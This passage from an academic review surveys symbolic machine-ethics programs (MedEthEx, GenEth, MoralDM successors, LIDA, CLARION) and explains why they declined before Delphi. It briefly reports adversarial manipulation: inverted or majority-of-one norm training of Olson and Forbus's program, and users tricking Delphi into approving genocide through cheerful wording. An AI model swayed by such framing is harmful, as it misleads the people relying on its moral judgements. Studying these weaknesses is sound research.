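Unlike SAGE, Islamic jurists state a rule that describes what a group of cases has in common. They do this in a form of analogical reasoning called qiyas, which Dehghani also discusses. The Qur'an forbids wine but does not mention nabidh, a drink made from dates. A jurist identifies intoxication as the reason for the ban on wine, finds that nabidh also intoxicates, and extends the ban to it. Anyone who disagrees can dispute the reason, for example by arguing that the original ban was an exception.

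MedEthEx, the medical program by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen, also produced a reason that people could inspect. It used inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule that fits every example with one answer and no example with the other. For each case, the designers scored both options (accepting a patient's refusal of treatment or trying again to persuade the patient) on three duties from −2 to +2, with negative scores for violating a duty and positive scores for satisfying it.

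Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic and will probably die without it. In one version the refusal comes from an irrational fear of medicine, and in the other from a long-standing religious belief:

| Option | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept a refusal based on fear | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Accept a refusal based on religion | −2 | −2 | +2 |

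In both versions, trying again is four points better on avoiding harm and on doing good. It is two points worse on autonomy if the patient is afraid, and three points worse if the patient is religious, because the religious refusal is fully autonomous. From four cases, MedEthEx learned to recommend trying again if accepting a refusal that is not fully autonomous would cause any harm or seriously fail to do good. So the health worker should try again with the frightened patient but accept the religious patient's decision.

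A doctor can read this rule and dispute it, which is harder to do with a library of merged cases. In practice, however, most of the disagreement would be about the scores. Someone has to decide that a fear of medicine makes a refusal less autonomous and that a religious belief does not, and MedEthEx did not learn how to make that judgment. Its designers wanted it to agree with ethicists, whereas Dehghani wanted MoralDM to reproduce the choices of ordinary people, including ones that an ethicist might consider mistaken.

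Anderson and Anderson later wrote GenEth (2014), which can learn rules for different kinds of dilemma. It builds up a list of relevant features as an ethicist describes and judges cases, rather than starting from a fixed list of duties. If two cases have identical features but opposite verdicts, the ethicist has to find a further difference between them or change one of the verdicts. This resembles the way a casuist refines a judgement, except that it ends in a general rule. When five ethicists each answered 28 multiple-choice questions about such dilemmas, 123 of their 140 answers (88 per cent) matched GenEth's.

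### From one person's stories to a society's norms

MoralDM modelled a group's majority view, but members of the same group also disagree. Blass and Forbus imagine a self-driving car that must either hit a child who has run into the road or swerve off a cliff and kill its passenger. They argue that two decent people could want different things from such a car, and that the passenger, not the engineers, should decide.

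*Interactive Learning and Analogical Chaining for Moral and Commonsense Reasoning* (Blass, 2016) proposed a version of MoralDM that would learn one person's morals through conversation. The user would tell the program a story, and it would collect similar stories from other people and ask the user which ones made the same moral point. SAGE would merge the stories that did, and the others would help mark the limits of the principle. The program would also chain analogies to fill in common sense. If a brick was dropped on someone, for example, it would infer that the person was hurt and, from the injury, that the person was unhappy. Learning would be complete when the merged case stopped changing and the program's predictions consistently agreed with the user. The paper is a dissertation plan and does not report a test of the whole system.

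Later work in Forbus's group used direct statements about how people should behave instead of stories. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2021) describes a program that learns from sentences such as "You should not eat in the bathroom." The program converts each sentence into a record of the behaviour, the place, and whether the behaviour is obligatory, optional or impermissible. It separately records how often people engage in the behaviour, so it can learn both that stealing is wrong and that people sometimes steal.

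Different people may say different things, and the program combines their statements using Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence that can leave some belief unassigned. Suppose a bus driver says that you may eat on the bus and a friend says that you should not. The program gives each statement a weight of 0.9 and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. It then multiplies the weights:

- Optional: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
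- Impermissible: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- Uncommitted: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
- Contradictory: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

It discards the contradictory part and rescales the rest to add up to 1. That leaves about 0.47 for each answer and 0.05 uncommitted, so the program has strong evidence on both sides but does not favor either answer.

After training on 100 sentences that stated a norm, mixed with 135 that did not, the program answered all 94 test questions correctly. This showed that it could extract and combine what people had told it. The test did not measure whether the norms were good.

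With the published weights, the program forms a belief when one side has just one more statement than the other. It accepts an answer when the midpoint between its lower and upper estimates of the evidence reaches 0.9, and a majority of one puts the midpoint at about 0.91, whether the split is two to one or 101 to 100. A small group could therefore teach the program something terrible if it outnumbered everyone else by one.

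In *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, Olson objects more generally to programs that learn morality purely from what people say, because they become ethical only if they happen to receive good inputs. To reduce this dependence on luck, in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, Olson and Forbus (2023) gave their program five principles that no testimony could override. Four forbid harming others, treating them unfairly, restricting their freedom and hindering their access to resources, and the fifth is a duty to help. If people say that kicking dogs is good, the program finds in its knowledge base that kicking a dog is a way of harming an agent, and rejects the claim.

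They tested the program in an "Inverted World", where the training data reversed every norm, so that hitting people and eating with one's fingers were both obligatory. The program was supposed to reject the first norm and accept the second, because table manners are a matter of convention. Without the principles, it got all 34 moral questions wrong. With them, it got 28 right and still adopted 74 of the 75 inverted conventions, all except the one about talking back to a teacher, which it classified as harm.

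The program correctly answered all 27 questions based on a prohibition, but only one of the seven based on the duty to help. A ban on harm covers every kind of harm, so the program could infer bans on hitting and kicking from it. But a duty to help does not make every form of help obligatory, and the program had no way to work out which forms were. The test also somewhat favoured the principles. When earlier studies disagreed about whether an item was moral or conventional, Olson and Forbus chose the label that fitted their principles, and they added any missing concepts to the knowledge base by hand.

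This program has nearly the opposite aim to Dehghani's work in Iran, which was meant to let MoralDM adopt the values of whatever culture supplied its stories. Olson and Forbus treat basic moral principles as universal and wanted a program that could conclude that a whole society was wrong. Their principles can still conflict. For example, a surgeon has to cut a patient to help them, so the program would derive both a duty to cause harm and a ban on causing it. The convoy problem would produce the same kind of conflict, between helping the people in one camp and harming those in the other. Olson and Forbus consider such contradictions useful because they identify moral dilemmas, and they suggest that a program might resolve them by comparing degrees of harm, as MoralDM did.

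Olson's dissertation, *A Formal Theory of Norms* (June 2025), extends this work with a method for working out what a person believes when their statements conflict. One of its demonstrations is SocialBot, a program that learns people's wishes about privacy from ordinary sentences and follows them as they change. In one example, Jan asks what Karli likes, and SocialBot refuses to answer because Karli considers it impermissible to share that information.

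## Moral deliberation in the LIDA and CLARION architectures

MoralDM and the norm-learning programs that followed it contain parts used only for moral questions, such as a list of sacred values or a set of moral axioms. In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, Wallach, Franklin and Allen (2010) argued that many moral decisions need no such parts. They described how LIDA, a cognitive architecture (a general design for a mind) designed by Franklin's group at the University of Memphis, could handle a moral dilemma using its ordinary way of choosing an action. They allowed that some moral decisions may need extra mechanisms, but did not describe them.

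They also wanted to bring together different sources of moral decisions, such as reasoning, sentiment, intuition and a moral grammar. Philosophers and cognitive scientists had each stressed one of these, and few had asked how a single mind combines them.

It is an open question whether the brain uses general-purpose processes to make moral choices. *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* describes an experiment in which people made either moral or perceptual choices about the same pictures, responding with the same kind of movement. The two kinds of choice produced different patterns of brain activity. This does not rule out LIDA's account. A moral choice in LIDA would call up different memories and feelings from a perceptual one, so activity should differ even if the same rules of competition governed both.

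### One cycle of perception and action

LIDA is a computer model of global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars published in 1988. In this theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that work in parallel and form coalitions, which compete for attention. The winning coalition occupies the global workspace and broadcasts the workspace's contents to all the other processes, which can then help deal with the situation. Baars identifies these contents with what the person is conscious of at that moment.

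In LIDA, small special-purpose programs called codelets do much of the work. The name comes from Copycat, an analogy program by Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell. LIDA repeats one cycle over and over. As an invented example, suppose a LIDA agent has a seat on a crowded train when a man with a walking stick gets on:

1. The agent perceives the scene. Its perceptual memory recognises the man and the stick, and they call up related memories. Structure-building codelets assemble all this into a model of the situation, in which the man is standing and may fall.
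2. Parts of the model compete for attention. Each attention codelet looks for one kind of content and gathers it into a coalition. One coalition might contain the man and another a message on the agent's phone. The most active coalition wins.
3. LIDA broadcasts the winning coalition to the whole system. The agent also learns from the broadcast.
4. The agent selects an action. Its procedural memory holds schemes, each with a context, an action and an expected result. Schemes whose context fits the broadcast become candidates, and LIDA picks one, such as standing up to offer the seat.

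A cycle takes about 300 milliseconds. Because cycles overlap, a person would complete five to ten each second. Wallach and colleagues cite neuroscience that is consistent with this rate, but they do not consider it conclusive.

The agent in this example is conscious of the man but not of choosing to stand. Wallach and colleagues think people make almost all their moral decisions this way, in a single cycle. Deliberation takes many cycles and usually begins when a situation seems new.

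### Proposals, objections and a timer

LIDA's model of deliberation borrows from William James's account of voluntary action in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). James describes someone lying in a warm bed on a freezing morning. They think of getting up, but the thought of the cold keeps them in bed. Then their attention drifts to the day ahead, the thought of getting up returns without the thought of the cold to block it, and they get up. James concluded that the idea of an action leads to the action unless another idea blocks it.

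Wallach and colleagues recast this as an exchange among proposers, objectors and supporters, using the example of a thirsty person. The idea of orange juice comes to mind, followed by the objection that it is too sweet. The person then considers beer, but it is too early in the day. The next thought is that orange juice is more nutritious. No further objection arises, so the person drinks orange juice.

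Each contribution comes from an attention codelet, and LIDA turns the contributions into a decision as follows:

1. A proposer codelet wins the competition for attention, and LIDA broadcasts its proposal.
2. The broadcast triggers a scheme for deliberating. This scheme puts the proposal into the workspace, where other codelets can respond to it, and creates a timekeeper codelet, which starts a timer.
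3. If an objection reaches consciousness, the timer stops and resets. A supporting idea or a new proposal starts it again from the beginning.
4. If the timer runs out, the proposed action enters the ordinary competition among actions with a strong advantage. It will almost certainly win unless there is an emergency.

In William James's account, an unopposed idea leads straight to action. LIDA adds a timer that gives its other codelets a few cycles to produce an objection.

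An agent like this could deliberate forever, so the design includes three safeguards. A codelet loses some activation each time it reaches consciousness, which makes it less likely to do so again. The timer runs for a little less time after each restart. A higher-level process could also watch the deliberation and pick an option if it went on too long, but nobody had implemented this as of 2010.

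Wallach and colleagues give no numbers for the timer, so this example of the second safeguard uses invented ones. Suppose the timer first runs for ten cycles, and each later run is a tenth shorter than the one before. The same objection arrives five cycles into each run, and the proposal comes back every time it is stopped. The timer then runs for 10, 9, 8.1, 7.3, 6.6, 5.9, 5.3 and 4.8 cycles. The objection stops the first seven runs but arrives too late to stop the eighth, so the agent acts without having found an answer to it.

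The first safeguard complicates this, because the objector and the proposer both weaken with use. According to Wallach and colleagues, a strongly activated rule will outlast a weak proposal and make the agent think of something better. They also accept that a deadline may force a decision while objections remain. The program's settings would determine which outcome occurs.

A supporting argument restarts the timer from the beginning. This helps a proposal after an objection, but if the timer is already running, it delays the decision and gives objectors another chance, so the proposal would have done better without support. Wallach and colleagues, however, suggest that supporting arguments help a proposal by giving it more time in consciousness, which takes more time off the timer.

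The design also treats acting and not acting differently. In the convoy dilemma, a proposal to redirect the trucks has to survive every objection until the timer runs out. Leaving them alone needs no proposal, because the trucks will continue to the first camp if the agent's attention moves on. An agent could therefore show something like omission bias without any rule in favour of inaction, whereas MoralDM's printed rules select inaction directly. But the timer shortens as deliberation continues, which makes a proposed action easier to accept and so counteracts the bias. Wallach and colleagues do not discuss omission bias, and the net effect would again depend on the settings.

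### Copying Photoshop

In the paper's moral example, your employer has bought a licence for Adobe Photoshop, and after getting used to it at work you feel like copying it onto your home computer. A proposer suggests this. An objector replies that it would be illegal, and stealing. A supporter points out that you would use the copy for work, which benefits the company that owns the licence. The next objection is that you would also use it for your own projects, and the reply is that most of the use would be for work.

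The first objection depends on the rule "thou shalt not steal", which LIDA stores in its memory for general knowledge. The agent already associates copying software with stealing, so the proposal activates the rule when it enters the workspace. An objector codelet combines the rule and the proposal into a coalition representing the idea that the agent should not copy Photoshop because that would be stealing. If this coalition wins the competition for attention, the timer stops. Supporters can also use rules.

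Much of the moral judgment lies in associating copying software with stealing, which happens before the objector acts. Some people would reject that association because the company still has its own copy. An agent without it would not retrieve the rule, so this objection would never arise. The encoders of MoralDM's stories took a similar moral position when they made the order to the convoy the cause of the 100 deaths. A LIDA agent could in principle learn the association from experience, but whoever arranged that experience would then have much of the encoder's influence.

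The printed exchange ends without a decision. The agent would copy the program if the objections faded. If they persisted, it would need another proposal, such as checking whether the licence covers a second computer, as some licences do. Being able to consider new proposals is an advantage over MoralDM, which compares only the options in its encoding. But a LIDA agent can propose checking the licence only if one of its codelets can produce that idea.

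### Feelings, habits and rules

Wallach and Allen had earlier distinguished two ways to build a machine that makes moral decisions. A top-down approach starts from a theory or a set of rules, such as utilitarianism or the Ten Commandments, and looks for a way to compute what it requires. A bottom-up approach lets moral behaviour develop through learning or simulated evolution, without specifying in advance how the machine should reach its decisions. They expected a capable moral agent to need both, and LIDA is their attempt to describe how the two could work together.

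The bottom-up part consists mainly of feelings. LIDA represents each feeling as a node in perceptual memory that is always positive or always negative, and the node's activation measures the feeling's current strength. When the agent repeatedly notices a thing and a feeling together, it learns to associate them, and LIDA uses this association instead of a stated value. Feelings help a coalition win attention, and they make some actions more likely than others. Stronger feelings increase learning up to a point, then interfere with it.

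Feelings are the only source of motivation in LIDA, and the values they produce need not be good. Wallach and colleagues give the example of prejudice, since an agent can develop negative feelings toward anyone outside its own group. Explicit rules can serve as a check, because an objector can cite a rule of equal treatment and stop the timer when a prejudiced proposal comes up. But the objection must first win the competition for attention, which feelings also influence. An agent with strong prejudices and no feelings about fairness might rarely become conscious of the rule.

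Rules can also turn into habits. If the agent often applies the rule about stealing to software, it may form a new node for the narrower rule that one should not copy software without a licence. This node gradually acquires links to negative feelings. Eventually, when the agent recognises that the rule covers a tempting situation, the node inhibits the proposer, so the idea of copying never comes up. People seem to change in this way too, since most adults who pass an unattended bag do not deliberate about taking it.

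An agent can also learn to permit an action out of habit. If it often deals with licences that allow a second copy, it can learn to make the copy in a single cycle, provided it has deliberated and allowed this at least once. It could learn to act on bad excuses in the same way. After the agent acts, an expectation codelet compares the result with what the agent predicted, and any discrepancy affects how readily it repeats the action. An agent that illegally copied Photoshop, expecting a free program, would find no discrepancy when it got one. The comparison can improve its morals only if the agent's predictions already include moral results, such as whether anyone suffered. Wallach and colleagues accept that LIDA itself is morally neutral.

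They also question whether a negative number attached to a node, which is how a program might represent distress, would affect a decision as much as distress does. A large enough number would have the same effect on the choice. It is harder to produce the right number for an unfamiliar situation, because people may rely on bodily reactions to judge such situations, and LIDA has none.

### What existed in code

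LIDA grew out of IDA (Intelligent Distribution Agent), a working program that found new postings for US Navy sailors at the end of a tour of duty. The added L stands for learning. IDA built and compared structures in its workspace over many cycles, so its designers had some evidence that this kind of deliberation could run on a computer. But IDA dealt with job assignments, and Wallach and colleagues do not report running a moral dilemma on either system. They could not have given LIDA the convoy story as text, because its designers had postponed work on language.

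Wallach and colleagues describe LIDA as only partly implemented, and call it a computational model because they had designed every module and most of the processes with implementation in mind. In 2010, the parts that matter most to moral decisions stood as follows:

| Part | State in 2010 |
|---|---|
| IDA, which assigned sailors to postings | Running |
| LIDA as a whole | Some parts running, others designed |
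| Learning to recognise things, remember events and perform actions | Designed, and partly implemented |
| Learning what to attend to | Not yet designed |
| Process that ends an overlong deliberation | Not implemented |
| Attention codelets for morally relevant information | Not yet designed |
| Understanding of other people's beliefs and intentions | Absent |

In LIDA, proposers, objectors and supporters are all attention codelets, and the architecture had no method for learning new ones. A programmer would therefore have to write the codelets for moral sensitivity by hand, such as one that notices distress in a face. A single general-purpose objector that could use any rule in memory would reduce this work, since LIDA can learn new rules. But it would still respond only to situations that the agent had already associated with a rule.

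In 2015 Tamas Madl and Franklin proposed a narrower application, an assistive care robot, using an approach they called constrained and incrementalist. Designers would give the robot a limited set of tasks, make sure it performed them acceptably, and extend its abilities gradually. This makes the missing codelets a more manageable problem, because a robot that fetches medicine and calls for help meets a limited range of moral situations, which would not include copying software, and its designers can try to list them. The restriction also gives up some of LIDA's appeal, because Wallach and colleagues had emphasised deliberation about new situations, which a narrow set of tasks is largely meant to avoid.

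### Drives in CLARION

Ron Sun, a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, used another general architecture, CLARION, to simulate data on moral judgement. CLARION has four subsystems, which handle actions, general knowledge, motivation and the monitoring of its own thinking. Each has an upper level of explicit knowledge, such as rules a person could state, and a lower level that uses neural networks to represent knowledge people cannot put into words. Sun uses motivation to explain morality, emotion and personality in CLARION.

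Motivation in CLARION begins with drives. Wilson, Sun and Lynch (2012), in *The CLARION Cognitive Architecture*, divide the basic ones into low-level drives, such as hunger, and high-level ones, which include fairness, honour and nurturance. Drives influence which goals the agent adopts, and its goals guide its actions. Sun's formula for the strength of a drive is:

strength = gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline

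The stimulus is how relevant the current situation is to the drive, and the deficit is how strong the agent's underlying need is. The gain and baseline are adjustable.

An invented example shows how this could affect a moral judgement. Suppose that harming someone activates a protective drive with a gain of 1, a deficit of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.1. If the agent would have to push a man to his death, the stimulus might be 0.8, which gives a strength of 0.5. If the agent would only press a button some distance away, the stimulus might be 0.3, which gives a strength of 0.25. A competing drive to rescue five other people, with a strength of 0.4, would be weaker than the protective drive in the first case and stronger in the second. CLARION chooses goals through a more elaborate process than this comparison, but a difference in drives could change its judgement in much the same way.

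### Two explanations of the footbridge

Sun's explanation competes with Joshua Greene's, the best-known theory in the psychology of moral judgement. Most people accept flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but reject pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path to save the five. Greene attributes this difference to a conflict between two processes. As *Moral judgment as information processing* summarises the theory, intuitive emotional responses drive judgements about rights and duties, while controlled reasoning supports judgements that favour the greater good. On this account, people reject pushing the man because it provokes a strong emotional response that flipping the switch does not.

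Bretz and Sun (2018), in *Two Models of Moral Judgment*, built one computational model of this conflict between emotion and reason and another of their own theory, in which judgements come from motivation. Sun published an early version of that theory in 2013. In Greene's theory, emotion and reason lead to opposite answers, whereas in CLARION emotion is itself a product of motivation, as Sun, Wilson and Lynch (2016) argue in *Emotion*. Both refusing and agreeing to push would then express things the person cares about.

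Sun (2016), in *Anatomy of the Mind*, a book about CLARION, lists three effects that such models have to reproduce. All of them appear in experiments by Greene's group:

- Physical force. In a study from 2009, about a third of participants approved of pushing the man with one's hands, but around six in ten approved of dropping him through a trapdoor by remote control.
- Intention. In the same study, physical force mattered mainly when the death was a means of stopping the trolley. Participants were much more tolerant when the rescuer had to run across the bridge to reach a switch and would knock somebody off on the way, so that the death was a foreseen side effect.
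- Cognitive load. In a study from 2008, participants judged dilemmas while also watching for a particular digit in a moving stream of numbers. The extra task slowed them down when they favoured the greater good but not when they rejected the sacrifice.

These data are harder to match than those used to test MoralDM, which gave a single majority answer for each dilemma. A model has to reproduce how approval changes when one feature of a story changes, and how long people take. A program that always chose inaction would reproduce none of the three effects.

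Bretz and Sun report that the motivational model accounts for both the data psychologists originally used to support the conflict theory and a wider range of data. They conclude that it describes human moral judgement more accurately than the conflict theory does. If the settings were comparable, this is a real advantage, because the conflict theory was meant to explain those original experiments.

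The significance of the advantage depends on how much freedom each model had. A theory with a dozen drives has more ways to fit a result than one with two processes. In the invented example above, two stimulus values, 0.8 and 0.3, produced the whole difference between pushing someone and pressing a button. A modeller who already knows that people dislike pushing can choose values that produce the dislike. MoralDM's designers worried about the same risk of tailoring, though there it would affect formal statements instead of numbers. The cognitive-load effect is harder to arrange this way because the same values have to produce both the judgements and the response times.

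Other researchers have kept the division between two processes and asked how people choose between them. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2023), in *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture*, argue that human moral decisions are robust partly because people use both moral rules and cost-benefit reasoning. Their program learns when to use each. In LIDA, by contrast, rules and consequences both enter a deliberation as proposals and objections, and whichever wins attention influences the decision.

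### Can an architecture be too general?

One objection to both projects is that an architecture this general can accommodate any moral judgement. A LIDA agent might copy Photoshop or refuse to, depending on how strongly its codelets are activated, and Wallach and colleagues do not specify the strengths. LIDA would therefore be consistent with an experiment in which most people copied the software and with one in which most refused.

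Defenders can reply that the architecture restricts how people reach a judgement, even if it allows any judgement in the end. Some restrictions follow from LIDA's design, although Wallach and colleagues did not test them:

| Feature of LIDA | What one would expect of people |
|---|---|
| Only one coalition reaches consciousness at a time | A distracting task delays any judgement that requires deliberation |
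| Codelets weaken each time they reach consciousness | An objection loses force when it comes to mind repeatedly |
| A deadline shortens the timer | People in a hurry more often act despite objections |
| Learning requires attention | A rule that never comes to mind cannot become a habit |

An experimenter could check all four predictions. MoralDM makes none of this kind because its designers modelled only the choice. The cognitive load experiment bears on the first prediction. The extra task slowed judgements in favour of the greater good but not refusals, so under LIDA the refusals must have come from a single cycle, without deliberation. Yet in the Photoshop example, the case for refusing comes from deliberation, when an objector cites a rule. A modeller could plausibly answer that the ban on killing has become automatic through long practice, whereas software licences are less familiar.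 But if the extra task had slowed only the refusals, the modeller could have supposed that people save the larger number automatically and need deliberation to hold back. Timing data can therefore test LIDA only if somebody specifies in advance which responses are automatic.

In their work on CLARION, Wilson and colleagues argue that cognitive architectures should be detailed theories that researchers test by using them to explain psychological data. Sun's book applies CLARION to many subjects besides morality, including skill learning, reasoning, personality and the effect of motivation on performance. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, had argued for this strategy in 1990. Unlike a model of one task, which can use whatever mechanisms suit that task, an architecture has to use the same mechanisms for every task, so each new subject leaves researchers less room to adjust it.

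The argument holds for CLARION's mechanisms, but it holds for parameter values only if they also stay the same across experiments. If the modellers choose new drive strengths for every experiment, CLARION's success with skill learning does not constrain its simulation of the footbridge dilemma. A stricter test would fit the drive strengths to the data on physical force, then use the same values to predict how the same people would respond to stories about intention.

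## Why development slowed or stopped

No experiment refuted these programs, and most of their designers kept using similar methods afterwards. They mostly stopped applying them to moral dilemmas, at different times:

| Program | Last test or main publication | What its designers did next |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller | Grading by five ethicists, 1995 | SIROCCO |
| SIROCCO | Full account, 2003 | Legal reasoning (Ashley), educational software (McLaren) |
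| MoralDM | Test on eight dilemmas, 2015 | Legal precedent (Blass), learning of norms (Olson) |
| LIDA, moral deliberation | No test of the 2010 design; care-robot proposal, 2015 | Other parts of the architecture |
| CLARION, moral judgement | Comparison of two models, 2018 | CLARION as a general architecture |

Ashley never stopped working on ethics entirely. The University of Pittsburgh School of Law's staff profile, *Kevin D. Ashley*, mentions several National Science Foundation grants for studying how people reason with cases in law and professional ethics, and Ashley's *Curriculum Vita* (2023) still lists both subjects. Dehghani moved to the University of Southern California and began studying moral language in large collections of text.

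Blass, who ran the last test of MoralDM, turned to law within three years. In 2016 Blass still planned a new version of MoralDM that would learn one person's morals through conversation. By the time of *Legal, Ethical, Customizable Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Blass was studying for a joint degree in law and computer science and wanted to use SAGE, the program that merges similar cases, to extract rules from court decisions. Researchers can check a rule extracted from earlier decisions against the rule a court applies in the next one, which they can't do with moral dilemmas.

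*The Illinois Intentional Tort Qualitative Dataset*, by Blass and Forbus, later presented Illinois cases on assault, battery, trespass and self-defence that a program had translated into formal statements. They applied analogy and rule learning to such material in *Analogical Reasoning, Generalization, and Rule Learning for Common Law Reasoning*, and Blass's 2023 dissertation was *Extracting and Applying Legal Rules from Precedent Cases*. Case-based reasoning remains an active subject in law more widely. Prakken's 2025 conference lecture, *AI & Law models of case-based reasoning and their applications*, describes how lawyers weigh factors for and against a conclusion and how past weighings constrain new decisions, an approach close to that of HYPO in the 1980s.

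Symbolic work on ethics also continues at Northwestern, where Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2025) used people's changing norms to guide a program's plans. Development therefore slowed more for programs that work through moral dilemmas than for the methods behind them.

### Counting the programs

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, searched eight databases for programs with explicit ethical content and found 49 papers describing 48 machines. They included designs detailed enough to implement, such as LIDA. More than half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a worked example. Of the rest, about half reported tests of the program and half gave a formal proof, which can show that a program follows its specification but not that the specification is morally sound.

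The older programs were rather well tested. Tolmeijer and colleagues classed Truth-Teller and SIROCCO as tested against experts and MoralDM as tested against ordinary people. Poor testing can hardly be the whole reason work on them stopped, since less well-tested programs kept appearing.

Symbolic machine ethics was probably growing just as the tests of MoralDM ended. Of the 49 papers in the survey, 25 appeared in the 21 years up to 2014 and 24 in the four years from 2015 to 2018. About two thirds of the later group still used logic or explicit rules, and only about a tenth of all the papers relied purely on learning. Some of the increase may come from how the papers were selected. When an author had described similar systems several times, the survey included only the most comprehensive paper, which may often be a late one.

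Case-based programs did not share in this growth. Only four of the 49 papers used case-based reasoning, and the latest two date from 2008. (The survey covers MoralDM through one of its 2008 papers, so it omits the 2015 test.) The decline therefore needs an explanation specific to case-based programs.

### Encoding and common sense

The labour of encoding input is the obvious candidate for why development slowed. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that only 27 per cent of the machines they reviewed processed their input automatically, so MoralDM's semi-automatic translation was ahead of most of the field. Even so, Blass and Forbus had to correct the translated stories by hand in 2015. For example, they added that when a trolley hits a bus, the passengers die, which a knowledge base of more than a million facts had not supplied.

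Ten years later, Olson used 17 sections of an existing knowledge base for a test with 109 different items about right and wrong conduct, and still had to add 120 facts and 20 rules, more than one addition per item. One of the rules states that banishing someone because of a disability is discriminatory. The number of additions per item should fall as knowledge accumulates, but the builders of large knowledge bases have hoped for this since the 1980s.

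Blass argued in 2016 that it is impossible to encode each individual's morals by hand, partly because moral norms vary so widely and partly because users may not understand their own morals well enough to write them down.

The labour of encoding stories limited how many anyone could test, but it does not explain the move to legal decisions. These are longer and more complicated than trolley problems, and Blass doubted in 2018 that the group's language program could translate them. The plan was to have experts translate whatever the program could not, so the group was apparently willing to do a lot of encoding if it expected enough in return.

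Hand-written rules also failed on unfamiliar content, as MoralDM's did on four of the 12 scenarios in its second experiment. Olson writes that systems built from explicit principles tend to be rigid and rarely scale to real use. Analogy, which was supposed to help with this, also needs common sense. In *Reasoning with Legal Cases*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2019) distinguish analogies between the standard factors of a legal dispute from analogies between things in the world. For example, police may search a car without a warrant, but whether they may search a motor home depends on whether it is more like a car or a house, which no list of legal factors settles. Atkinson and Bench-Capon concluded that programs could reproduce past analogies of this kind, but that making them for new situations was infeasible and likely to remain so without a comprehensive store of common sense.

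This was a fair diagnosis of symbolic programs, but it predicted later developments poorly because it assumed that somebody would have to write the common sense down. Language models have since acquired a great deal of it from text. A current model can readily list ways a motor home resembles a car and a house.

### Tests that did not add up

Each group tested its program differently, so nobody could say whether one program improved on another. Ethicists graded Truth-Teller's prose, McLaren and Ashley compared SIROCCO's suggestions with a professional board's citations, and MoralDM's designers compared its choices with those of a majority. The exception was Blass and Forbus's comparison of their version of MoralDM with the original, but their version reached a perfect score, so that test could not measure further progress. Moving on to fables would have meant encoding them.

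Tolmeijer and colleagues found that machine ethics as a whole had no benchmarks, no agreed tasks and few data sets, and that its researchers formed clusters that seldom communicated. They recommended benchmarks for particular professions, with answers that experts agree on.

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue that a benchmark for ethics is impossible. A benchmark needs correct answers, and researchers often use moral dilemmas as the questions. But philosophers use dilemmas to show where theories conflict. A utilitarian would push a man off a footbridge to save five people, while a Kantian would refuse to use him as a means. Marking either answer as correct takes a side in that conflict, and marking any answer as correct assumes that there are objective moral facts. LaCroix and Luccioni propose asking instead which values a system follows and whose values they are.

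This argument is weaker against models of human decision making, because experimenters can find out what most people choose. Psychologists could have supplied a large set of dilemmas with the distribution of people's answers to each, varied enough that a program could not succeed by always choosing inaction. The lack of such a set was a practical failure. The objection is more serious for programs that advise people, but McLaren and Ashley partly answered it in SIROCCO by measuring agreement with a named authority and leaving open whether the authority was right.

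### Money, users and doctoral students

Several of these projects had outside funding, which weakens the case that a shortage of money slowed development. Besides the grants to Ashley, the Office of Naval Research paid for Blass and Forbus's work on MoralDM, and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and an IBM fellowship supported Olson's work. But a funder of research on analogy or social reasoning has no particular reason to favor moral dilemmas, and the researchers could apply the same tools to another subject.

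There is little sign that users wanted these programs. MoralDM answered questions that psychologists had already put to people, so nobody outside research needed its answers. SIROCCO could plausibly have served engineers and students, but someone had to encode a case before the program could help with it. Only about one in five machines in the survey had a user interface, and authors rarely published their code. Forbus's group did release part of its software. Neuroscience News' *Making Computers Reason and Learn by Analogy* reports that the Structure-Mapping Engine was released with 5,000 examples, and that such a system needs only a handful of stories to learn to decide as people do in experiments. That claim rests on very few dilemmas, and anyone who wanted to repeat the result would also have needed the knowledge base and the encoded stories.

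The reliance on doctoral students probably mattered as much. SIROCCO came out of McLaren's dissertation, MoralDM out of Dehghani's and EA NLU out of Tomai's, and Blass's 2016 plan was a dissertation proposal. Students have to produce original work and then find a job, so they have little reason to spend years enlarging a predecessor's set of test cases. A line of research with few users and no shared benchmark can easily end when one person graduates.

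### Delphi and the models that followed

In October 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues, many of them at the Allen Institute for AI, released Delphi, a language model that answers moral questions in ordinary English. They trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations, taken from existing collections written mostly by crowd workers. In their first published results, human evaluators accepted 92.1 per cent of Delphi's answers, compared with 52.3 per cent for GPT-3, a general-purpose model without this training.

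Anyone could put questions to Delphi online, and users soon found ways to mislead it. For example, it would approve of genocide if the question added that this would make everybody happy. It also gave prejudiced answers when asked to compare groups of people. The accuracy figure described Delphi's performance on questions like those in its training data, which seldom described atrocities in cheerful terms. MoralDM could not have read such a question, but cheerful wording could not have misled it, because its rules counted deaths and ignored tone.

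Delphi appeared six years after the last test of MoralDM and 18 years after the main account of SIROCCO, so it cannot have stopped either. Encoding, missing common sense, isolated tests and student turnover were already holding the programs back before 2015. Language models are the reason so few people returned to the programs later. *Beyond Verdicts*, a review by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), found 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Two date from 2020, 14 from 2023 and 34 from 2024, and the number was doubling about every 14 months. Researchers who still want to model human moral choice can also use other tools, such as the reinforcement learning in *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture*.

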